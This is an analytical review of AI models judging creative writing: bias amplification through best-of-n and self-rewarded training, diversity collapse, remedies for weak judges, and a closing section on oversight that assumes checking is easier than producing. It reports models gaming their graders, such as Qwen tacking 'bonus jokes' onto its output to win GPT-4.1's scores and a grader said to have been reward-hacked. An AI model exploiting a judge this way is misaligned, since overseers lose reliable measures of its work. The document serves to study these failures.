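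One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion. We can't use the measure of meaning to judge which essays were better, but this edit plainly made the essay worse.

Repeating the process can narrow the text further. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model that keeps paraphrasing its own output soon alternates between a few phrasings. Professional writers noticed a similar sameness in the story-writing tool described in *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), which can generate several candidates, criticise them and keep the best. They praised its scenes and structure but called its writing "generic" and "corny". The underlying model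 may write that way anyway, but Mirowski and colleagues suspect that their automatic rater, which they built partly to reduce inconsistencies, could also filter out the surprises that experienced writers want.

If a baker tells the model that customers can't spell "Feuilletage", it will probably suggest a name they can spell. Repeated requests just to improve the name give the model no standard but its own, and will probably lead to a name more like the ones it usually writes.

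## When does a model's own selection amplify its biases?

Suppose the judge choosing among the bakery names prefers ornate ones, such as "The Gilded Crumb at Daybreak", while customers don't care about ornateness. Keeping the judge's favourites will make the names better on average, but also more ornate. If ornateness grows faster than quality as the baker strengthens or repeats the selection, the selection amplifies the judge's bias.

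### A judge that likes ornate names

To see how fast each trait grows, let Q be a name's quality and R its ornateness, both in standard deviations above the average for the prompt. Suppose that both follow a bell curve, that they are independent, and that the judge's score is:

S = 0.2Q + 0.6R + 0.77Z

Z is again random noise, scaled so that the score correlates with quality at 0.2 and with ornateness at 0.6.

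The formula for selection on quality alone applies to each trait separately, so with 16 names each trait rises by 1.77 standard deviations times its correlation with the score. Quality rises by 0.35 standard deviations and ornateness by 1.06. Someone who measured only quality would conclude that the judge is weak but useful, and would miss the larger rise in ornateness.

Suppose customers dislike ornateness, and each extra standard deviation of it cancels half a standard deviation of quality. (Q now means quality apart from ornateness.) The judge's pick from 16 names gains 0.35 from quality and loses 0.53 from ornateness, so it is 0.18 worse than a random name. Generating more names makes the pick even worse. The pick would match a random name if each standard deviation of ornateness cancelled only a third of a standard deviation of quality, because the judge gives ornateness three times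 as much weight as quality.

Customers may also tolerate moderately ornate names and dislike only extreme ones. The last column below uses a penalty of 0.2 × R², which is small for ordinary names and grows quickly for unusual ones. All figures are changes from a random pick, in standard deviations.

| Names generated | Ornateness | Quality, if ornateness is harmless | Quality, if harm is steady | Quality, if only extremes harm |
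|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.62 | +0.21 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| 16 | +1.06 | +0.35 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| 100 | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 1,000 | +1.94 | +0.65 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

In the last column, the gain peaks at around ten names and becomes a small loss by 1,000. A developer who tested the judge with only 4 and then 16 names would not see that loss.

### When the winners become training data

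Suppose a developer trains the model on the winning names, generates 16 new ones for each bakery, and repeats the process. If the retrained model matched the winners' average and produced as much variety as before, each round would add another 0.35 to quality and 1.06 to ornateness. After three rounds, the average name would be more ornate than 99.9% of the original ones.

In practice the winners vary less than the full list, because the judge has discarded most of the plain names. If the model copies the winners' reduced variety as well as their average, three rounds raise quality by about 0.84 and ornateness by about 2.5. The spread in ornateness, the trait the judge overvalues, shrinks by 29%, while the spread in quality shrinks by only 3%.

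Both calculations assume that the judge stays the same. If the same model writes and judges the names, training it on ornate names might also strengthen its preference for them. The 0.6 would then rise each round, and ornateness would grow even faster.

### Conditions for amplification

A model's selection amplifies a bias only if the judge values some trait more than readers do. The candidates must also differ in that trait, since choosing among 16 equally ornate names can't increase ornateness. The selection must be strong or repeated, because picking the better of two names adds only 0.34 to ornateness. Finally, the bias must go uncorrected by anything outside the judge, such as customers' ratings or a rule against names of more than three words, either of which could correct it.

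Removing one condition can improve quality as well as limit the bias. If the baker compares only names that are equally ornate, ornateness no longer influences the choice. The judge's correlation with quality then rises from 0.2 to 0.25, and the gain in quality from choosing among 16 names rises from 0.35 to 0.44.

A biased judge can still be worth using. Its picks will beat random ones if the trait it overvalues is harmless, or if the baker chooses once from a short list and the harm is small. Readers may even share the judge's preference. The Llama judge's preference for AI stories, for example, partly exaggerated what readers preferred. The best check is to have people rate both the judge's picks and random picks, drawn from as many candidates as the baker plans to use, because their ratings will include any harm the bias does.

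### Nonsense that GPT models rated highly

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for an overvalued trait of this kind in OpenAI's models. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story from March 2026, describes the experiments. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then gradually added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality.

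The most extreme versions barely made sense. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with photons "whispering prayers". The models rated it highly. Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently rated nonsense above plainer text, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower how the models rated it.

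The size of the effect is unclear, because The Star reports no scores. The starting text was deliberately flat, so a model could reasonably prefer a more stylish version. The high marks for text with no discernible meaning are harder to defend. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved, told AFP that humans may not be so different, but the story mentions no human ratings that could settle this.

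Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. A newer model's training data might also have included writing about the experiment. Either way, the models still favoured other nonsense.

Heilig also conjectures that this happens because OpenAI trained its models with rewards from model judges, which taught them to write what other models rate highly. The experiments don't test this conjecture, because they only measure how the models judge text that Heilig supplied. The models could instead have learned from human writing that dense, obscure prose often wins praise, which would affect both what they write and what they rate highly. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing two copies of a model, one trained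 with a model judge's rewards and one without.

The taste would also do little harm in an ordinary best-of-16. A model asked for a story about a rainy street will rarely produce anything as strange as Heilig's extreme versions, and the judge can only choose from those 16 samples. Repeated training is riskier because each round shifts what the model writes, so text that was once too rare to appear can become common.

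### A muddled story that won

A less extreme example comes from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that automatic evaluation fails. For its leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, professional writers made over 5,000 blind comparisons between models' responses. Surge also examined how EQ-Bench, a rival leaderboard whose automatic grader is based on Claude 3.7, would have judged the same writing.

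For one request, Gemini 3 Flash and a model then ranked second on EQ-Bench each wrote a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The second-ranked model's story had four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended years after college, when the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Several human judges unanimously preferred Gemini's story, and one said the other story's final paragraph sounded like gibberish.

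The automatic grader chose the muddled story, strongly preferring it on originality, writing quality, following the instructions and even coherence. But it preferred Gemini's story on avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload". The grader therefore detected the excess but gave it too little weight, as the judge in the two-trait model does.

Graders can also overvalue traits other than ornateness. In another example, a distraught mother wanted help writing a text message. The human judge preferred a firm, honest message by GPT-5.2, but the automatic grader preferred a response formatted like an FAQ. The grader cited that response's clear organisation and detail, though it noted that the format was less realistic. In both cases, the grader favoured text that had more of an easily identifiable trait.

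Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time. If that figure is right, the bell-curve model implies a correlation of about −0.22 with the experts' taste, and selection by this grader would make writing worse however many candidates it chose from. But "as little as" suggests the low end of a range, and the company chose which examples to publish. Surge AI also says the grader "appears to have been reward-hacked", meaning that a model exploited the grader's tendency to overrate literary devices. A single comparison can reveal that tendency, but it can't show whether anyone trained a model to exploit it.

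### Training a model to be funny

An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, trained a model on a judge's scores. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote jokes, and GPT-4.1 scored them. Over many rounds, reinforcement learning made the jokes with above-average scores more likely.

When GPT-4.1 only rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, Qwen ended up repeating well-known jokes. The experimenters then gave GPT-4.1 a detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. Scores rose, and Qwen learned to write absurdities. One joke that featured a tiny alien spaceship scored 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. Qwen also learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 scored favourably.

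A third version of the rubric rewarded only humour and told GPT-4.1 to consider originality. Scores rose again, and the best jokes reached 9 out of 10, but Qwen kept writing about people swindled by the devil. The experimenters resumed training from an earlier version of the model, and it still ended up with an absurd joke. Changing the rubric changed which of GPT-4.1's preferences the training amplified, but it didn't make GPT-4.1 better at judging humour.

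The claim that the jokes weren't funny rests on the taste of the experimenters and commenters, since no panel of readers rated them. Some commenters thought a better prompt would fix the judge. One got Claude to lower its rating of a joke from 6 to 3 by asking for complete honesty. Another tried something similar, and Claude called the joke disjointed but still gave it 7.

A third commenter was surprised at how hard it was to write a prompt that produced sensible scores. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a joke about searching for one's family history in a sourdough starter, under a rule that allowed no humour until the last sentence. The commenter couldn't understand the joke, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it funnier than the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes.

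### How developers train on a model's own judgement

Developers use the same method on a much larger scale. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers and supply the reward. For creative writing and open-ended questions, some developers let a model supply it. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes this most clearly.

For these tasks, Kimi K2 writes several responses to each request, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs. Moonshot first trained it for this role on human and other preference data, and gave it written criteria. Some criteria describe general virtues, such as clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Others forbid tricks, including opening with a compliment to the user and explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's staff wrote further criteria for specific kinds of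 request. The critic can treat some criteria as mandatory, but it may weigh the others against its own learned preferences.

The training step then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = average of (r − r̄ − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

Here r is the reward for a response, r̄ is the average reward for all responses to the same request, and τ controls how far each step can go. The loss is lowest when a response's new probability is about its old probability times e^((r − r̄)/τ), so a smaller τ means stronger selection. This reweighting is a smooth version of the one in Song and colleagues' definition of the generation-verification gap.

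In the two-trait model, with the judge's score as the reward and τ set to 1, one complete step of this kind would raise quality by 0.2 and ornateness by 0.6. Real steps are partial, but training takes many of them, so a bias too small to matter in one best-of-n choice can become important.

Moonshot's criteria penalise disclaimers and hedging, and they favour a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. *Kimi K2* warns that the model may therefore sound too certain about ambiguous or subjective matters. GPT-6 Astra did the opposite when it revised paragraphs for an imagined reviewer, adding qualifications that the originals didn't support. The direction of the bias can depend on the criteria as much as on the model.

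The training also includes three measures that should limit amplification. Moonshot caps the length of responses and penalises any that exceed the cap, which counters judges' tendency to favour longer text. It mixes in high-quality, hand-selected examples. It also keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that making the critic more accurate about mathematics will also make it more reliable about writing.

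That last theory is doubtful when applied to taste. Checking answers may teach a critic to read carefully and catch contradictions, which would also help it judge stories, but mathematics problems can't teach it how many metaphors readers will tolerate. *Kimi K2* credits the whole process with improving creative writing and other abilities, and reports that the finished model won 85% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. However, a language model judged that test, and results for the finished model don't isolate the effect of self-critique.

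Human evaluations are mixed. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall on LMArena and first among open models, based on more than 3,000 votes, so training partly on its own judgement clearly didn't ruin it for general use. Expert writers at Surge AI later found its business writing competent but its creative writing often strained, with phrases such as "prognosticative pastry". They praised a story by its successor, Kimi 2.5, as creative and original. Amplification would produce strained phrases, but many models that write them may have learned to do so in other ways.

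More recent research lets models write the criteria as well as apply them. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a model writes a rubric for each request, and a model then scores the response on every item and comments on its strengths and weaknesses. The critic in *UniCreative* (2026) sets five criteria for each request. For long fiction, its instructions suggest plot structure, consistent characters and pacing. For poems and slogans, they suggest conciseness, uniqueness, emotional or visual impact and aesthetic appeal.

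Criteria that fit the request are probably better than one list for everything, since a criterion like foreshadowing is irrelevant to a slogan. But when a model chooses its own criteria, its biases can affect both which criteria it chooses and how it applies them. For example, a model that favors ornate imagery could choose "visual impact" as a criterion and then overrate ornate text on it.

### Where variety disappears

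The two-trait model predicts that repeated selection makes outputs more alike. Trained models do write less varied text than their base models, which have only learned to predict text. But judging is only one possible cause, because developers usually train a base model in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning often comes last and rewards the model's own answers.

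Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release the intermediate versions. They had each version write 16 responses per prompt across 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety:

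| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while it was being trained to imitate example answers, before any training rewarded its own choices. The examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source was the main reason for the loss. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, then regained some variety after training on examples from a wider range of sources. Switching off the Think model's reasoning didn't restore variety in general, so the reasoning format isn't the only cause of the narrowing.

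Stories narrowed especially sharply. By a measure that counts how many of the 16 responses are effectively distinct, the base model wrote 6.9 different stories per prompt, and the finished Think and Instruct models wrote about 2.6. The Think model's wording became more varied at the same time, so it used a wider range of phrases to write more similar stories. (The stories still differed in their particulars, according to a test for contradictions between them.)

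A GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so readers of a single story may well have benefited from the training. Someone choosing among 16 stories would benefit less than that number suggests, because so few of them are distinct. Even an excellent judge would have less to choose from, though a biased one could also do less further damage.

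This study shows that variety can collapse without the model judging its own work, but it can't establish whether judging makes the collapse worse. Preference training removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, and Instruct's data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. But Instruct also started that stage with more variety to lose, and Karouzos and colleagues favour this explanation. None of the reinforcement learning rewarded creative writing, and RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety in stories while winning only about half of its comparisons with the base model.

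Even a perfectly accurate reward can reduce variety. Reinforcement learning with checked answers on school mathematics problems reduced Instruct's variety by a further 37% of the base model's level. Part of such a loss is welcome, because the model stops giving wrong answers. A story has no set of wrong answers to remove, so a narrower range is harder to justify.

### Does the judge narrow along with the writer?

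If training also made judges favor familiar text more strongly, each round of selection would be more biased than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this on successive versions of two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both families' stories became more predictable. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per piece of text for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Most of the change came with fine-tuning, in line with the results for Olmo 3's Think version.

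As judges, the trained models hardly changed in their preference for predictable stories. The models compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family, and the analysis measured how much they favoured the more predictable story, controlling for length. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. Zephyr's final version slightly favoured the less predictable story.

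With only ten prompts, the study can't rule out a small effect. For an average pair, the lean could have grown by up to 2.7 points, which would roughly double the OLMo-2 base model's original lean. The results count against the idea that a writer's habits automatically become the judge's preferences. But the judges went through ordinary training, so the results don't show what would happen in a loop like Kimi K2's, where a model is trained repeatedly on its own verdicts.

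Training also made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared. In a check, the judges compared real stories with scrambled versions containing the same words. Both base models reliably preferred the real story, but every trained version failed to do so when asked which response was more "creative". Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time.

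The same judges passed the check when asked which response was better. These are small models, and a current one would probably recognise scrambled words. But the high ratings that nonsense received in Heilig's tests suggest that newer models can fail similarly on less obvious cases. A developer who rewards creativity should therefore first check that the judge prefers a story to the same words in random order.

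## What makes a model a better judge of taste?

The most effective remedies so far give the judge information it lacks about what particular people like. Adding more judges has helped less, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Asking a judge to choose between a story and a copy with its words scrambled can reveal that the judge is bad, but doesn't improve it.

### Learning from people's choices

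Training on human choices has the strongest record. Models trained this way best predicted both Reddit votes and headline clicks, and some were far smaller than the judges they beat.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a judge on edits instead. Professional writers had revised 1,282 paragraphs by language models, for example by cutting clichés and needless exposition, and each edit implied that the new version was better. A small model learned from 1,000 of these paragraphs to score text from 1 to 10 and to pick the better of two passages. The table shows how often it and two prompted models picked the preferred passage in five collections of pairs:

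| Pairs | Trained model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short human and AI passages | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Long stories, some by AI | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| AI paragraphs and experts' edits | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Award-winning authors and writing students | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Chat responses, judged by a crowd | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

The trained model's ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from the first and third rows. A commercial AI detector got every pair in the first row right, so a judge can succeed there just by spotting and rejecting AI text. The third row uses the same kind of edits as the training data. On the other three rows, o3 did as well or better. The model had learned what professional editors dislike about AI prose, but this didn't make it a better judge of other writing.

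Still, in best-of-n a judge usually has to choose among pieces of AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and had fine-tuned versions of those models write 20 edits of each draft. The trained judge discarded any edit that it scored below the draft, then picked the highest-scoring one. Nine professional writers, three per set, ranked the draft, the judge's pick and a random edit from those that remained.

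The judge's picks had an average rank of 1.58, the random edits 2.09 and the drafts 2.26, where 1 is best, so the picks won about 71% of their comparisons with the other two versions. Random edits were only slightly better than the drafts, so most of the gain came from choosing well. We can't calculate recovery because the writers never saw the other edits, but this is rare evidence that experts can prefer a judge's choice to a random one.

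Training brought a model close to expert level at judging cartoon captions. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, then tested it on 100 other cartoons.

| Judge | Top ten against about 1,000th | Thirties against just above 300th |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 82.4% | 63.2% |
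| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so chance could explain both the model's small lead over their average and the best expert's lead over the model. The model's input also included cartoon descriptions that people had corrected and another model's explanations of why each caption was funny. Without the explanations, the fine-tuned model scored 79.4% on the easier pairs.

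Describing the audience in the prompt was a poor substitute for training. The researchers asked GPT-4o to judge as personas including a lawyer, a literature student and Bob Mankoff. The best persona raised its accuracy by three percentage points, and the Mankoff persona didn't raise it at all.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer judges. People compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and could choose either answer or call a tie. For advertisements without a sponsorship label, training Qwen3-8B on these choices raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 55.8%. The best of eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached 50.3%. People preferred unlabelled advertisements late in the answer and labelled ones after it, but seven of the eight judges favoured the end in both cases.

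A trained judge learns the taste of the people who supplied the data, which other people may not share. The judge trained on professional edits predicted the crowd's choices no better than chance, and the best reward model for Reddit stories scored close to chance on four other writing tests.

Training can also reward a judge for being right by luck. With only two options, a judge can pick the winner for a bad reason, and the training then reinforces the reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to prevent this with 12,000 comparisons that came with human critiques and 48,000 that recorded only the winner. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the points that a good explanation should cover, then checked the judge's explanation against the list:

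explanation score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the judge got right, u is the number it missed, and e is the number it got wrong. The judge received a fixed reward plus a bonus based on this score for a correct verdict, and nothing for a wrong one, however good its explanation. On all seven tests, including LitBench, the method beat the alternatives that Li and colleagues tried.

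### Giving the judge an example

A judge that can't learn from thousands of choices may still benefit from seeing one good piece of writing. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, gave GPT-5.2 a rubric, a set of desired traits and a high-quality reference text for each writing task. They removed each in turn and measured how often the judge preferred the same response as expert annotators:

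| Task | All three | No rubric | No traits | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 78% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| Write from a short request | 92% | 72% | 76% | 56% |

The reference mattered most on every task. Without it, the judge was barely better than chance on writing from a short request. The test seems to have used only about 50 pairs per task, but a drop of 36 percentage points is much too large to be luck.

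But these references were unusually informative. Feng and colleagues started with professional texts, then wrote a request that each text would satisfy. In 10.5% of cases, a model's version replaced the professional text because people preferred it in a blind comparison. The judge therefore saw an excellent answer to the exact request. A baker who already had a name that good could use it and wouldn't need to have the other ten judged.

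More realistically, the baker could show the judge good names for other bakeries. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried something similar. They gave GPT-4o five examples of the judging task, which raised its average accuracy from 40.9% to 54.3%. More examples didn't help. Nearly half of the gain came from comparisons between short human and AI passages, where GPT-4o had preferred the AI text almost every time.

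A judge given a reference story may reward only stories that resemble the reference, which is also a risk when a judge is shown its own story.

### Why more judges add little

Taking a vote among several unreliable judges helps when they make different mistakes. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tried voting on 330 A/B tests, in which websites had shown two versions of a page to real visitors. Gemini 3 Flash saw screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times on which had won. The results were mostly negative. They are more credible than a success would have been, because Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions.

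The judge's majority verdicts matched the outcomes with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.14. On about half of the tests, Dooskin also tried a larger Gemini model and a different prompt. Verdicts from the two models agreed at 0.74, and verdicts from the two prompts at 0.88, but each judge's verdicts agreed with the outcomes at only about 0.2.

A standard formula estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

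independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging n independent votes divides the random variation by n. If the votes have an average pairwise correlation of r, averaging divides the variation only by n/(1 + (n − 1)r). When r = 1, 16 votes count as one. Dooskin's estimates of r ranged from 0.34 to 0.51. At r = 0.47, 16 votes count as 16/(1 + 15 × 0.47), or about two independent votes, and even a million would count as only 1/0.47, or about 2.1.

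To see what this means for the baker, suppose each judge's scores correlate with customers' ratings at 0.2 and with each other at 0.47. The average score of n judges then correlates with customers' ratings at:

0.2 / √(0.47 + 0.53/n)

The correlation is 0.20 for one judge, 0.26 for four and 0.28 for sixteen, and it never exceeds 0.29. Under the bell-curve assumptions, using sixteen judges instead of one would raise recovery from 20% to 28%. A single judge with a correlation of 0.3 would still do better than any number of these judges.

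Using models from different companies as judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority answer of 100 people. The nine votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In one of three datasets, the panel scored 78% and its best member 84%.

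A panel of judges can still beat its best member, as 21 judge configurations did in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product information for online shops. Because their errors were correlated, the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing families didn't make errors independent when all the judges shared a prompt. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the benefit of adding judges levelled off at about three.

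People have the same problem. Dooskin asked 15 professionals with at least two years' experience of A/B testing to predict 50 of the outcomes. Their predictions tended to agree (a kappa of 0.53) but were no more accurate than chance, and their votes carried as much information as about 1.8 independent votes. The professionals and the models may have learned the same beliefs about what makes a web page work.

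### Letting the judge abstain

A judge doesn't have to answer every time. Dooskin tried accepting its verdict only when enough of its votes agreed, and measured the results on tests with statistically significant outcomes:

| Votes that must agree | Share of all tests called | Kappa with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 49% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 38% | 0.27 |
| All | 25% | 0.17 |

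The 80% rule nearly tripled the kappa, but the plausible range for the resulting kappa runs from 0.03 to 0.56, and Dooskin singled out this rule after comparing all four. Kappa fell as the rule became stricter, although unanimous verdicts should have been the best if agreement among votes were a good sign of accuracy. Chance could explain these differences.

Dooskin then checked the unanimous rule on 109 other tests. The judge gave a verdict on 33 and was right 76% of the time, with a kappa of −0.10. Always choosing the newer version of the page would have been right 94% of the time. Thirty-three verdicts are too few to confirm or refute the earlier result.

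The unanimous verdicts were very consistent, however. An earlier run of the judge had reached the same verdict in all 31 shared cases. For one test, all 36 votes across two panels favoured an interactive introduction, but visitors responded better to a plain sign-up page. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the same pattern in two small judges. The judges repeated their scores exactly more than 90% of the time, but those scores correlated with people's at only 0.28 and 0.34.

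Confidence was more informative in the judge trained on professional edits. An individual expert preferred the version it scored higher 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. This may be because the scores came from experts' preferences, but the task was also different.

*SCOPE* (2026) gives a more principled rule for when a judge should abstain. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method combines the two answers into a measure of uncertainty. It then uses labelled examples to set a cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to longer lists by narrowing them before the judge picks a winner or abstains.

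The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. Disagreement between people also limits how often the judge can answer. If customers split 60 to 40 on most pairs of names, a judge that had to predict individual choices with 90% accuracy would abstain almost every time.

### Changing what the judge values

One could try to remove a judge's known bias directly. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this with self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. As a model reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers that separated biased verdicts from unbiased ones, then added that pattern to the model's activations as it judged.

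They found the pattern in two ways, by averaging over many examples and by optimising it on a few, and compared both with preference training. Three other models decided which summary was really better. The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed when the judge didn't know who wrote the summaries:

| Method | Wrong votes for itself | Right votes for itself | Right votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
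| Averaged pattern | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised pattern | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal method would reverse every wrong vote and none of the right ones. The averaged pattern made the judge vote for GPT-3.5 most of the time, whichever summary was better. The optimised pattern corrected nearly all of the wrong votes but reversed about half of the right ones. Preference training corrected fewer wrong votes but also reversed far fewer right ones. A prompt that reminded the model about self-preference corrected none of the wrong votes.

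*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had more success by separating how a judge rates each attribute of a response from how much weight it gives that attribute. It had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. After two models with a strong position bias were excluded, judges that chose different winners still agreed 86% of the time on which response had more of an attribute. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home workout plan was better, but all 19 rated the same plan as more specific.

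Cao and colleagues kept these attribute verdicts and changed only their weights:

chance that A wins = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response has more of one attribute, and its weight w sets how much that attribute counts. The constant b allows for a general lean towards A or B, and σ converts the total into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights to the choices the judge was supposed to match. On new pairs of responses, average agreement with those choices rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Leaving out one dataset with unusually obvious differences in style reduces the gain from 5.5 percentage points to 4.0.

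This method needs little data. With 256 labels from each dataset, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 66.7% to 70.8%, while fine-tuning on the same number of labels gave 66.4%. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better on three of the four models tested.

Reweighting suits a judge like EQ-Bench's grader, which flagged "poetic overload" in a muddled story but preferred the story anyway. It can't help when what readers like isn't on the list of attributes, or when a judge misjudges an attribute. For instance, judges that picked different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time. The 17 datasets also include benchmark scores and choices made by AI, so the gain on stories or names could be larger or smaller.

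### Choosing among outputs now

Anyone selecting among a model's outputs today should first check whether the judge chooses well on that task.

1. Take about 100 real requests and generate as many candidates for each as in normal use. Have people from the intended audience rate every candidate without knowing which one the judge prefers.
2. Have the judge choose from the same candidates. If it compares pairs, show it each pair in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that a verdict that changes with the order should count as a tie or go to a person. This will happen often, since even the steadiest judge in Ai and colleagues' study was inconsistent on 24% of comparisons.
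3. Calculate recovery, which compares the judge's picks with random ones. With four candidates per request, luck typically moves the result by about eight percentage points, and more if the ratings are noisy. Check the judge against a simple rule too, such as always choosing the longest candidate.
4. If recovery is close to zero, let people choose, or pick at random. A few hundred human choices may be enough to reweight the judge's attributes, and a few thousand to fine-tune it. Test the new judge on requests that played no part in its training.
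5. Use the judge only where it clearly prefers one candidate, and leave the close calls to people. They should also review a random sample of the clear ones, because a judge can be confident, consistent and wrong.

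## What does this mean for oversight that relies on checking being easier than producing?

Several plans for keeping advanced AI under control have AI systems do difficult work while people check it, often with help from other AI systems. This saves effort only if checking the work is easier than producing it. Otherwise, people must either do the work themselves or accept work they can't evaluate. Models' weak record as judges of stories and names is a reason to doubt that checking is easier, but these plans mostly involve other kinds of work.

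### The case for easier checking

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for the assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Leike proposed building an AI that could do this research, so that people could spend their time evaluating its output. He called the idea that evaluation is easier than generation "a very general principle" and wrote that it holds for alignment research too.

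He gives examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, including how nice each is to hold. Employers must be able to judge staff in much less time than the staff spend working, or promotions would be random.

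Academic review is the example closest to oversight. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. In an experiment that sent the same papers to two committees, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

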